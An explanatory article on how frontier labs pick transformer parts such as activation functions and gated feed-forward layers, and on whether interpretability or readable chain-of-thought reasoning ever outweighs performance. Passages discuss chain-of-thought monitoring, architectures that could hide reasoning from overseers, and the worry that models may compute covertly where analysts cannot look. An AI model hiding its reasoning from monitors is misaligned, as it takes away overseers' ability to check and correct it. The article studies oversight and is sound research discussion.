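# How frontier AI labs choose model architectures, and whether ease of analysis ever decides

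## Parts of a transformer and what makes them easy or hard to analyze

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions improve. Developers don't set the weights by hand, but they do choose the architecture, the fixed sequence of operations that uses them. Nearly every current language model uses some version of the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Developers have since replaced most of its original parts at least once.

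Replacing a part of a transformer to make the model better or cheaper can also make it easier or harder to work out what the model computes. AI labs want better and cheaper models because they compete on quality and price. Researchers disagree about whether a lab would ever choose a part because it makes a model easier to analyze, and whether the lab could stay competitive if its rivals didn't use that part.

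### One token through the model

Take the text "The capital of France is". Software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model's first step replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Follow the last token, "is". Its vector is the start of the residual stream at that position: a running vector to which every later layer adds something. The layers come in blocks, often dozens of them, and each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the block as two additions:

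h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the block and h″ is what the next block receives. The formulas leave out normalization. In most current models, each layer works on a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard size, because otherwise dozens of additions could make training unstable.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains many heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query at the last position, "is", with the key at each position so far, and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, and a fourth matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream.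 If a head puts most of its weight on "France", information about France ends up at the last position.

The feed-forward layer handles each position separately. In its original form it computes

FeedForward(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector, commonly to about four times its length, and W₂ returns it to its original length. Between these two steps, the activation function σ acts on each number separately. The 2017 transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many recent models instead use a gated layer called SwiGLU. According to Barez and colleagues, feed-forward layers often perform factual recall, so this is a likely place for "France" and "capital" to turn into something like "Paris".

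After the last block, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability.

A transformer is easier to analyze because every layer adds to the same vector. The final vector therefore equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward layers. An analyst can split the score for "Paris" into contributions and see which heads and layers supplied most of it, though it is harder to say what each contribution means. Normalization complicates the sum a little, because the rescaling depends on the whole vector. For a fixed input, though, Barez and colleagues treat most of this step as foldable into the neighboring weights, which leaves a single scaling factor.

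### Loss, and how labs test a part

Developers judge most architectural choices by loss. For a single prediction, loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Loss is measured in nats, and developers report its average over a large body of text that the model did not see in training. Some instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss.

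*Evaluation*, a chapter of an online course on language models, illustrates the scale of losses. A model that guesses uniformly among 248,320 tokens has a perplexity of 248,320, or a loss of about 12.4 nats. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, reached a perplexity of 20.5 on one standard test text, about 3.0 nats, and 1.92 on another, about 0.65 nats. Since the same model got both results, losses on different texts are a poor guide to which model is better. On the same text, the losses of two good architectures often differ by a few hundredths of a nat.

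To test whether a part is useful, developers run an ablation, in which they change that part, hold the rest fixed and measure the effect on loss. A wider feed-forward layer will usually lower the loss simply because it has more weights, so careful tests match compute, giving both models the same number of arithmetic operations in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per training token, so a model with a billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If a new part adds weights, developers have to offset them with a narrower layer or fewer tokens. Even then the match is imperfect, since two designs with equal operation counts can run at quite different speeds on real chips.

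Labs run these tests on small models first because they are cheaper to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A run near that ceiling would cost as much as about 800,000 runs of the billion-weight model above. A lab can try many variants on small models and scale up only the promising ones.

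This works to the extent that small models predict large ones. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on raw text. But a result can change with scale. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, first tried SoLU, an activation function they had designed to make models easier to analyze, it hurt performance more in the larger models, so testing only the smallest ones would have understated the penalty.

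### Two senses of analyzability

Analyzability here means how far people can work out what a model computes. They have two quite different kinds of material to work from.

One object of analysis is the model's internals, meaning its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). For the prompt about France, an analyst might look for the heads that moved information from "France" to the last position, then test the finding by altering those heads and measuring how the probability of "Paris" changes. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

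The other is text. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer a hard question, and a person or another program can read it without any knowledge of neurons. This helps only if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, which nothing in the architecture guarantees. It doesn't help when the model answers in one step, as it does with "Paris".

An architectural change can affect one sense of ease of analysis but not the other. A new activation function may make the internals clearer without affecting whether the written reasoning is honest, while a design that lets the model compute for longer before it writes anything threatens the written reasoning first. Loss is an average of prediction errors and doesn't measure ease of analysis in either sense, so two models with the same loss may differ greatly in how much an analyst can learn from them. An ablation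 will not show that difference unless somebody also measures it.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Most of the difficulty in analyzing a transformer's internals comes from the feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues compare the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables, and a line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for. Their group had avoided this problem in small attention-only models by rewriting the computation to eliminate the intermediate activations. The activation function in a feed-forward layer prevents that rewriting, so understanding the layer requires finding out what its activations represent.

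The obvious place to look is the individual coordinates, and there is a reason to hope that they mean something. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on which directions the coordinates point in. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, which gives (1.41, 0), then apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1). Researchers say that a layer with such a function has a privileged basis, and they usually keep the word "neuron" for the coordinates of a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such function acting on it. Normalization aside, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices on either side to compensate, and get a model with identical outputs, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to stand for anything in particular.

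A privileged basis makes it possible, but not certain, that neurons will line up with features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an image-recognition neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They found that neurons without a clear meaning are especially common in language models.

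One explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A small case from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how three features can share two. Give each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
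| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only B is present, at strength 1, the two neurons hold (−0.5, 0.87). Taking the dot product of this vector with each feature's direction gives −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. ReLU then sets the negative values to 0, so the readout is 0, 1, 0, which is correct. The first neuron's value changes for all three features, so someone who looked at it alone could not tell what it was for.

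The readout becomes inaccurate when features occur together. When A and B are both present, it is 0.5, 0.5, 0, which is half their true strengths. When all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the neurons hold (0, 0), which makes this input indistinguishable by any method from one with no features. Sharing neurons is therefore worthwhile only if the features are rare. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 0.03% of them. Giving A and B a neuron each and dropping C would instead cause errors on the 1% of inputs where C is present.

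Training can find such arrangements without anyone asking for them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. A network with no ReLU never did this. For that linear case the loss is roughly

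L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the price of directions that overlap, and in a linear network it always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. ReLU removes much of that price, since negative interference costs nothing when only one feature is present. The −0.5s in the three-feature example disappeared for the same reason.

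If large models work like this, polysemantic neurons lower the loss, and a design that removes them will tend to raise it. Developers would then have to give up at least some performance or compute to make a model easier to analyze, compared with a standard model of equal budget.

It is not settled that large language models use superposition. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues give a simpler case. If two features stored along the axes of a plane, one neuron per axis, are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. An analyst could undo the rotation and read each feature from a single neuron. How much must be given up to make a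 model analyzable depends heavily on how much of its polysemanticity is of this harmless kind, and the toy models cannot show that.

### What the public record covers

Public evidence about real architectures is uneven. Some developers release their weights, so anyone who downloads a model can see which parts it has, which is how outsiders know that Meta's Llama 3 uses SwiGLU. Several of these developers also publish ablations in their technical reports, but they have more reason to report tests that support the final design than unsuccessful ones.

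The companies that keep their weights private disclose far less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and gave Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney no points for information about the model, a category that includes size and architecture. Anthropic is not among those six, but it did not submit a report, so the index team compiled one. Some developers that release weights also scored low overall, including DeepSeek with 32 out of 100 and Alibaba with 26. The index covers much more than architecture, including training data and the effects of deployment, so a developer can score low even if its architecture is fully public.

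In late 2026 two of the closed labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, published data on their pretraining losses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's losses back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on November 22. Pachocki conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the decline has been about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Kaplan responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve, remarking that "labs rarely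 share this kind of data".

These disclosures are of limited use for questions about architecture. A falling curve shows that training improved, but not whether the cause was a better attention layer, better data or a larger budget. OpenAI also measured its losses on text from its own codebase, so nobody outside the company can run a rival design on the same test. McCandlish's figure for training compute bounds what the models cost but doesn't identify their parts. The firmest evidence about Google is older. The index gave it a zero for model information, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) ties that score to Gemini 2.5.

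Claims about what goes on inside the closed labs therefore rest mostly on statements by their staff and on press reports. These are weak evidence of which parts a model has, and weaker evidence of why the lab chose them. If a lab once tested a more analyzable design and dropped it because its loss was a few hundredths of a nat higher, the result is probably in an internal document.

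## Four views on whether an analyzable design can win

Researchers were arguing about analyzable designs before anyone had much evidence on them. They disagree mostly about the performance or compute that a developer gives up to make a model easier to analyze. Some expect this sacrifice to keep such designs out of the leading models. Others think good design can reduce it, or that labs can avoid it by analyzing ordinary models after training. Still others think labs will have to deliberately accept some of it.

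### Competition rules such designs out

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

- Labs choose the parts that give the best performance per unit of compute.
- The properties that make a model hard to analyze also lower its loss, so removing them costs performance.
- A lab that pays a cost its rivals skip will fall behind, unless it drops the design.

It follows that no leading model will keep a design that someone chose for its analyzability.

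Elhage and colleagues, who designed SoLU at Anthropic, made the commercial part of this argument in 2022, although they wanted an analyzable design to succeed. They noted that analyzability is trivial to achieve if performance doesn't matter, since one could replace any network with a linear regression. The difficult case is a design that is much easier to analyze but performs slightly worse. The largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train, so a company that adopted such a design would have to spend millions more to match the original performance. This, they wrote, "seems like a tough sell, even if the interpretability improvements were dramatic". They thought such a trade might still be worth making, but doubted that companies would agree to it.

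This kind of penalty grows with the budget. If a design needs 10% more compute to reach the same loss, it adds $100,000 to a million-dollar training run and $100 million to a billion-dollar one. If the lab makes up the difference with a larger model, it also pays more every time someone uses the model.

The premise about loss rests on superposition. If standard networks use it, a design that gives each neuron a single feature must drop some features or add neurons. Adding neurons may not help for long, because the list of useful features has no obvious end. A larger model can split "German text" into German contracts and German recipes, and each split lowers the loss a little.

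Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give a reason to expect a cost even without superposition. Imagine a model with one neuron that either fires or doesn't. Its input always has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. There are two ways to use the neuron:

- It fires only for A. The model then predicts A's token with certainty, but on the other three quarters of inputs it has to guess among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82 nats.
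- It fires for both A and B. The model now always has to guess between two tokens, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because it divides the cases evenly and so carries more information. Bricken and colleagues concluded from this reasoning and their experiments that language models will generally learn polysemantic neurons even under constraints that make superposition impossible.

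Both arguments are about individual neurons. If they are right, requiring each neuron to have only one meaning lowers performance, but a design might make a model easier to analyze in some other way.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to the SoLU paper with a more troubling version of the claim that analyzability involves a tradeoff. Gwern asked whether every attempt to make models interpretable might end up favoring covert computation, in which part of the network looks simple to analysts while the important computation happens where their methods can't detect it. The research field as a whole could have the same effect, because researchers look for designs that seem analyzable and perform almost as well as standard ones. If real analyzability always reduces performance, the designs that meet both criteria will tend to be those that only seem analyzable. SoLU's designers had a related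 suspicion that their function hid some features while clarifying others. This possibility is hard to rule out in general, but supporters of a particular design can answer it by showing that the parts they understand account for nearly all of the model's performance.

### The cost can be made small

More optimistic researchers reason as follows:

- Many architectures reach about the same performance for the same compute.
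- Those architectures differ widely in how easy they are to analyze.
- When two designs perform alike, a lab loses nothing by taking the more analyzable one.

So an analyzable design can win once somebody finds a good enough one.

Elhage and colleagues propose the first two premises as a hypothesis. They compare themselves to engineers who must reverse-engineer a program but can also design the hardware it runs on, and they suggest designing the hardware to make the reverse-engineering easier. The hypothesis fits their remark that a design that performs worse would be a tough sell. They expected labs to reject such designs, so they looked for one that performed no worse.

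In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) start from the gated layers that most current models use. These layers multiply two projections of the input, after passing one of them through an activation function. Without the activation function, each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Linear algebra can decompose this sum using only the weights. This works even when a neuron has more than one meaning, so the example with four features doesn't count against it. Pearce and colleagues call the bilinear layer a drop-in replacement and report that it performs only slightly worse than SwiGLU. But Elhage and colleagues expected companies to refuse a design that performs even slightly worse.

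The developer Guide Labs's central claim is that making a model interpretable reduces its capability only slightly, and that the loss does not grow with scale. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's report on a model called Steerling-8B, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers treat training like a law of nature, whose results they may observe but not change. Guide Labs instead trains a model to make its predictions partly through concepts that have human-readable names. Because it builds such models, it has an interest in the claim being accepted.

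In a more ambitious form of the argument, making a model easier to analyze also improves its performance. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, a forum comment, starts from the idea that training is a search for the categories the world really divides into. A constraint hurts performance only if it gets in the way of that search. If people discover some of the right categories themselves and build them in, the search becomes easier, and the model should be both more capable and more interpretable. Labs would then almost certainly adopt the design for ordinary commercial reasons. This depends on people finding the right structure by hand well enough to beat what training finds unaided.

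Superposition also doesn't settle how much an analyzable design must sacrifice, because the argument holds the number of neurons fixed, while labs pay for arithmetic operations. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, has far more neurons than an ordinary model with the same operation count. If idle neurons required no computation, a designer could replace a neuron that has four meanings with four separate ones, and usually only one of them would be active. But real hardware can't skip individual neurons that efficiently, and Bricken and colleagues' example suggests that training might give the new neurons several meanings too.

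### Labs can analyze a standard model afterwards

A lab might not need a special design at all. The argument for this is:

- A developer can inspect every weight and activation of a model it has trained.
- Methods that work on a finished model can recover enough of its computation for the purposes that matter, such as detecting deception.
- These methods leave the model's performance unchanged.

On this view labs can choose an architecture on performance alone, and the analysts can take whatever model results.

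Bricken and colleagues reached this position after trying to build a model without superposition. This was one of three strategies their group at Anthropic had listed; the others were to decompose ordinary models after training or to combine the two approaches. They first expected that such a model would be possible but would perform much worse, and they wanted one anyway as a research tool. After much work they judged the approach "more fundamentally non-viable", because the models' neurons remained polysemantic even without superposition.

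They turned to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant vector. Most of the fᵢ are zero for any given input. Sparsity might work here, though it failed in the language model itself, because the autoencoder minimizes the squared error of its reconstruction. Under that loss, a unit with several meanings does not necessarily have an advantage.

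Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a broader reason to study finished models. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that developers grow these systems more than they build them. Developers set the conditions for growth but can't predict the exact structure that results. If so, people can only find out what a model contains by looking inside it once it exists.

Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks this optimism undermines itself. *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) compares an engineered system to a car, whose faulty parts a mechanic can replace, and a trained network to an elephant, which nobody knows how to adjust. If trained networks really consist of simple parts that people can find and understand, engineers should also be able to build competitive systems from such parts. If networks don't, analyzing them after training will be hard too. Either way, Krueger sees no good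 reason to favor reverse engineering over engineering.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the two tasks need different levels of understanding. People might be able to trace any given behavior to a few understandable pieces and still not know how to choose and assemble all the pieces of a working model. Training with a large amount of compute could do this much more easily. This argument seems right, if incomplete, because recognizing how a mechanism works is often easier than inventing it. Krueger conceded that such an argument might exist, but pointed out that analysts still have to extract the mechanism from the trained model. Krueger suggested that people "do some of both".

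This argument depends on what counts as "enough". In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, observed that an analyst can get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger suspected that a reliable answer would require that kind of detail. They could both be right if partial analysis catches some lies but can't show that there are none.

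Madsen and colleagues object instead that standard training never ties an explanation to the computation it is supposed to explain. An analyst may find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Likewise, a sparse feature may help reconstruct an activation vector without being a real unit of the computation. Analysts can test a feature by altering it and watching the output, but they have to do so case by case.

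People inside the large labs have also disagreed. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary hostile to the field, Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. A month later, Amodei published an essay that was optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. That one team lost confidence in one method doesn't show that analysis after training will fail. But even on Amodei's timetable, the tools would arrive between 2030 and 2035, and labs will train many models before then.

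### Labs have to treat analyzability as a constraint

The remaining argument is mostly about written reasoning, and it goes like this:

- Current models are partly readable because of the way labs happen to build and train them.
- Changes that make models better or cheaper can remove that readability.
- Tests of performance do not reveal the loss.

Readability will therefore survive only if labs set out to protect it, and are willing to turn down some improvements.

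Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain where the readability comes from. Information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text. Because models learn from human writing, people can usually understand that text, though it may be incomplete.

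Labs adopted chains of thought because writing out the steps improved models' answers. Being able to monitor models by reading those steps was a side effect. Competition could lead labs to give it up, since a model whose architecture let it reason for longer in its internal state would not need to write the steps down. OpenAI has since reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

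Those who want a constraint differ on how strict it should be. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability and other safety measures when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They say a developer that deploys a new architecture without readable reasoning should explain why in the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. They would let a lab accept a small loss of monitorability in return for much better alignment, and they warn that a rigid commitment could block more effective safety methods. Winter (2026), in the Lawfare article *Suspicious Minds*, is stricter, saying that gains in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI.

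The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading labs founded, is somewhere in between. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability methods offer similar insight. Taken literally, this advice doesn't require a lab to give up anything, because it applies only when the designs are otherwise equal. The brief goes further in one example, in which a developer turns down a slight capability improvement because the change would make the reasoning much less legible. The Forum adds that other considerations may override its advice.

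Support for the principle doesn't tell us what a lab will do when following it requires a sacrifice. The 2025 paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, writing in a personal capacity. One is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes Pachocki's part in the earlier warning.

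A shared rule would be easier for a lab to keep than one it set for itself, because no leading lab falls behind the others if they all turn down the same improvement. Once one lab adopts the improvement, the rest have to choose between keeping the rule and keeping their competitive position. So far the proposals from Korbak and colleagues and from the Forum are voluntary, and a lab that ignored them would face criticism but no penalty.

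### Where the views fit together

Much of this disagreement is about predictions, and several of the views can be true at once. Someone who believes labs will never sacrifice anything for ease of analysis can still expect them to adopt an analyzable design that requires no sacrifice. The same person might put most of their effort into analyzing standard models because they think labs won't supply any other kind.

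Design and later analysis can also support each other. Pearce and colleagues find input and output features with the sparse methods that other researchers apply to finished models, then use the weights of the bilinear layer to work out how the input features produce the output features. An ordinary activation function would make that last step much harder. An architecture could therefore be worth choosing if it made the tools for finished models work better, even if researchers could learn nothing from the architecture alone.

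The Forum prefers written reasoning only until analysis of a model's internals can replace it. If the tools for that analysis improve quickly, labs would need the constraint for only a few years. Otherwise, it has no natural end, and the improvements that labs turn down could add up.

Competition might also favor readable reasoning while working against analyzable internals, or the reverse. It has already favored readable reasoning once, when chains of thought improved performance. A lab could reject every activation function designed for analysis and still refuse an architecture that hides reasoning.

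Some of the claims conflict. The penalty for using an analyzable design can't be both negligible and large enough to rule the design out, and labs can't refuse every performance penalty while accepting some for the sake of monitoring. If methods for analyzing finished models are good enough, the choice of architecture matters much less than supporters of analyzable designs believe.

### Four factual questions

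**How closely do labs' choices track measured merit?** If labs adopt a component only after careful tests at matched compute, even a small performance penalty could exclude an analyzable design. If they often copy a successful model, or can't reliably measure differences of a hundredth of a nat, such a design has a better chance. But a lab that keeps its current layer out of habit won't switch to an analyzable one merely because it performs equally well.

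**How much extra compute does an analyzable design need, and does the multiple grow with scale?** Tests on small models can give a misleading answer. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C⁻ᵅ, where C is compute. If an analyzable design and a standard one have the same α, the analyzable one might need 1.1 times the compute to reach the same loss at every scale. But if its α is 0.048 and the standard design's is 0.050, that multiple rises by a factor of about 1.8 over a millionfold increase in compute, from 1.1 to nearly 2. A test on small models would find that the analyzable design needs 10% more compute and could easily miss the difference in α.

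Whether analysis after training is enough depends on its purpose and on whether the tools keep working as models get larger and their architectures change. A tool that finds some features may help a developer debug a model, but ruling out hidden deception would take a nearly complete account of what the model computes.

**Do labs ever give up performance for analyzability?** The clearest evidence would be a lab choosing the more analyzable design despite knowing that an alternative was better or cheaper. A lab hasn't faced that choice if it gives up nothing by adopting an analyzable part, or if it keeps written reasoning because its models still need it to solve hard problems. Labs seldom publish the designs they reject, so outsiders could miss both cases where a lab made this sacrifice and cases where it refused to.

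## Feed-forward layers: from ReLU to SwiGLU

The feed-forward layer is a good place to check how closely labs' choices follow test results. Most current models use a version that a short 2020 paper introduced, and several developers have since published their own tests of it.

### The formulas and the price of a gate

The simplest way to change the original feed-forward layer is to replace its activation function, ReLU. For a single number z, the usual candidates are

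ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Some papers call Swish "SiLU". GELU and Swish are smooth versions of ReLU that let small negative values through. At z = −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU −0.16 and Swish −0.27. At z = 3 all three give between 2.86 and 3.

A gated layer has three matrices instead of two. Two of them, W and V, project the input h to Wh and Vh. The layer multiplies these entry by entry (⊗), usually after passing Wh through a function, and the third matrix, W₂, maps the product back to the residual stream.

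| Layer | Formula |
|---|---|
| GLU | W₂[sigmoid(Wh) ⊗ Vh] |
| Bilinear | W₂[Wh ⊗ Vh] |
| ReGLU | W₂[ReLU(Wh) ⊗ Vh] |
| GEGLU | W₂[GELU(Wh) ⊗ Vh] |
| SwiGLU | W₂[Swish(Wh) ⊗ Vh] |

Dauphin and others introduced GLU in 2016 and also suggested leaving out the sigmoid, which gives the bilinear layer. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer added ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU, and tested all five variants in a transformer.

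If a hidden unit's entry in Vh is 2 and its entry in Wh is 3, SwiGLU produces about 5.7 and the bilinear layer produces 6. If the entry in Wh is −3 instead, SwiGLU's gate almost closes and the output is about −0.3, while the bilinear layer, which has no closed state, produces −6.

At the same hidden width, the third matrix would make the layer 50% larger. Shazeer paid for it by cutting the hidden width by a third. The test model's residual stream has width 768, and its ordinary feed-forward layers have 3,072 hidden units. The gated versions have 2,048:

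ungated: 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights

gated: 3 × 768 × 2,048 = 4,718,592 weights

The number of multiplications per token stays the same too. For the same amount of computation, a gated layer has a third fewer hidden units than an ungated one, and each unit depends on two learned directions in the residual stream instead of one.

### Shazeer's experiment

Shazeer tested the designs in Google's T5-base, which has a 12-layer encoder that reads a passage with segments missing and a 12-layer decoder that writes the missing text. Shazeer trained one copy with each kind of feed-forward layer for 524,288 steps on a large collection of web text. Each run covered about 42 billion tokens of input and output and, at 0.15 seconds a step, took about 22 hours on a 32-core machine. Shazeer also trained four copies of each design for an eighth as long to measure how much the loss varies by chance.

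| Layer | Loss after 65,536 steps, four runs (spread) | Loss after 524,288 steps, one run | Gain over ReLU in the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 | – |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 | −0.002 |
| Swish | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 | −0.006 |
| GLU | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 | 0.014 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 | 0.029 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 | 0.032 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 | 0.041 |
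| GEGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 | 0.044 |

SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU is unlikely to be chance. It was 0.053 nats in the short runs, several times the spread, and 0.041 nats in the full run, which means about 4% lower perplexity. The 0.003-nat gap between GEGLU and SwiGLU is smaller than the spread, so the experiment can't rank them. Shazeer measured the noise only in the short runs and trained each design in full only once, so small gaps between the full runs are somewhat uncertain.

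The smooth functions gave no lasting improvement on their own. GELU beat ReLU by 0.014 in the short runs, but by the end of training ReLU was level with it or slightly ahead. Several of the best-known language models of the time, including BERT and the first GPT, had already switched from ReLU to GELU.

Most of the improvement came from the multiplication. The bilinear layer, which has no activation function, got about 70% of SwiGLU's gain over ReLU, in the short runs as well as the full one. The original GLU got only a third, so a sigmoid on the gate was worse than no activation at all. The bilinear layer is also the one that analysts can study using only its weights. A lab that still used ReLU in 2020 could have switched to it and had a better model that was also easier to analyze, though its loss would have been 0.012 nats higher than with SwiGLU.

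Shazeer then fine-tuned each model on language-understanding tasks. The gated layers mostly did better than the ungated ones, but no single layer was best on every benchmark. ReGLU had the best average on GLUE (84.67, against 83.80 for ReLU), and SwiGLU had the best average on the harder SuperGLUE (74.56 against 72.76). The bilinear layer had the most exact answers on SQuAD, a question-answering test (83.82 against 83.18). Shazeer fine-tuned each model only once and reported the best checkpoint for each task, so small differences mean little.

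The paper ends without a theory. Of the new layers Shazeer wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

### How SwiGLU spread

Google used SwiGLU in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model announced in April 2022. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of architectures, lists it among PaLM's many changes to the standard decoder, along with a different arrangement of layers and form of attention. Meta's LLaMA followed in February 2023. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) name PaLM as the inspiration, cite Shazeer's paper, and give their reason as "to improve the performance". They used Shazeer's narrower hidden layer, whereas PaLM had kept the full width, which added weights. They published no ablation of the change.

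LLaMA's developers relied on evidence from a rather different setting. Shazeer had tested an encoder-decoder that fills gaps in text, while LLaMA is a decoder that predicts the next token. LLaMA's largest version also trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than thirty times as many as Shazeer used.

Two other developers of that period did publish their own comparisons, and both kept GELU. Before building its large model, BLOOM, the BigScience collaboration trained otherwise similar models with SwiGLU and GELU on 112 billion tokens. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) gives average scores of 42.95 for SwiGLU and 42.79 for GELU on tasks the models had not trained for. BigScience chose GELU because SwiGLU at first seemed slower. The team later traced most of the slowdown to the hidden width, which it had cut by about a third to 5,456. That isn't a multiple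 of 32, the number of threads a GPU runs together. BigScience recommended SwiGLU for future models, but the finding came too late for BLOOM.

The developers of Falcon had a more lasting objection: gated layers need more memory during training. Shazeer had seen "no apparent computational drawbacks", but the machine must store the inputs to the activation step until it has computed the gradients, and a gated layer has two sets of these inputs. In T5-base, that means storing 2 × 2,048 = 4,096 numbers per token instead of 3,072, a third more for the same number of weights. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) explains that the team decided against gated layers because it was training on chips with 40 gigabytes of memory to save money and had found no clear benefit on downstream tasks.

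These results don't contradict Shazeer's, because downstream task scores are a coarse measure and a gain of 0.04 nats could easily fail to show up in them. But it is odd that the team that made the layer famous published no test of it, when the teams that did publish one decided against using it.

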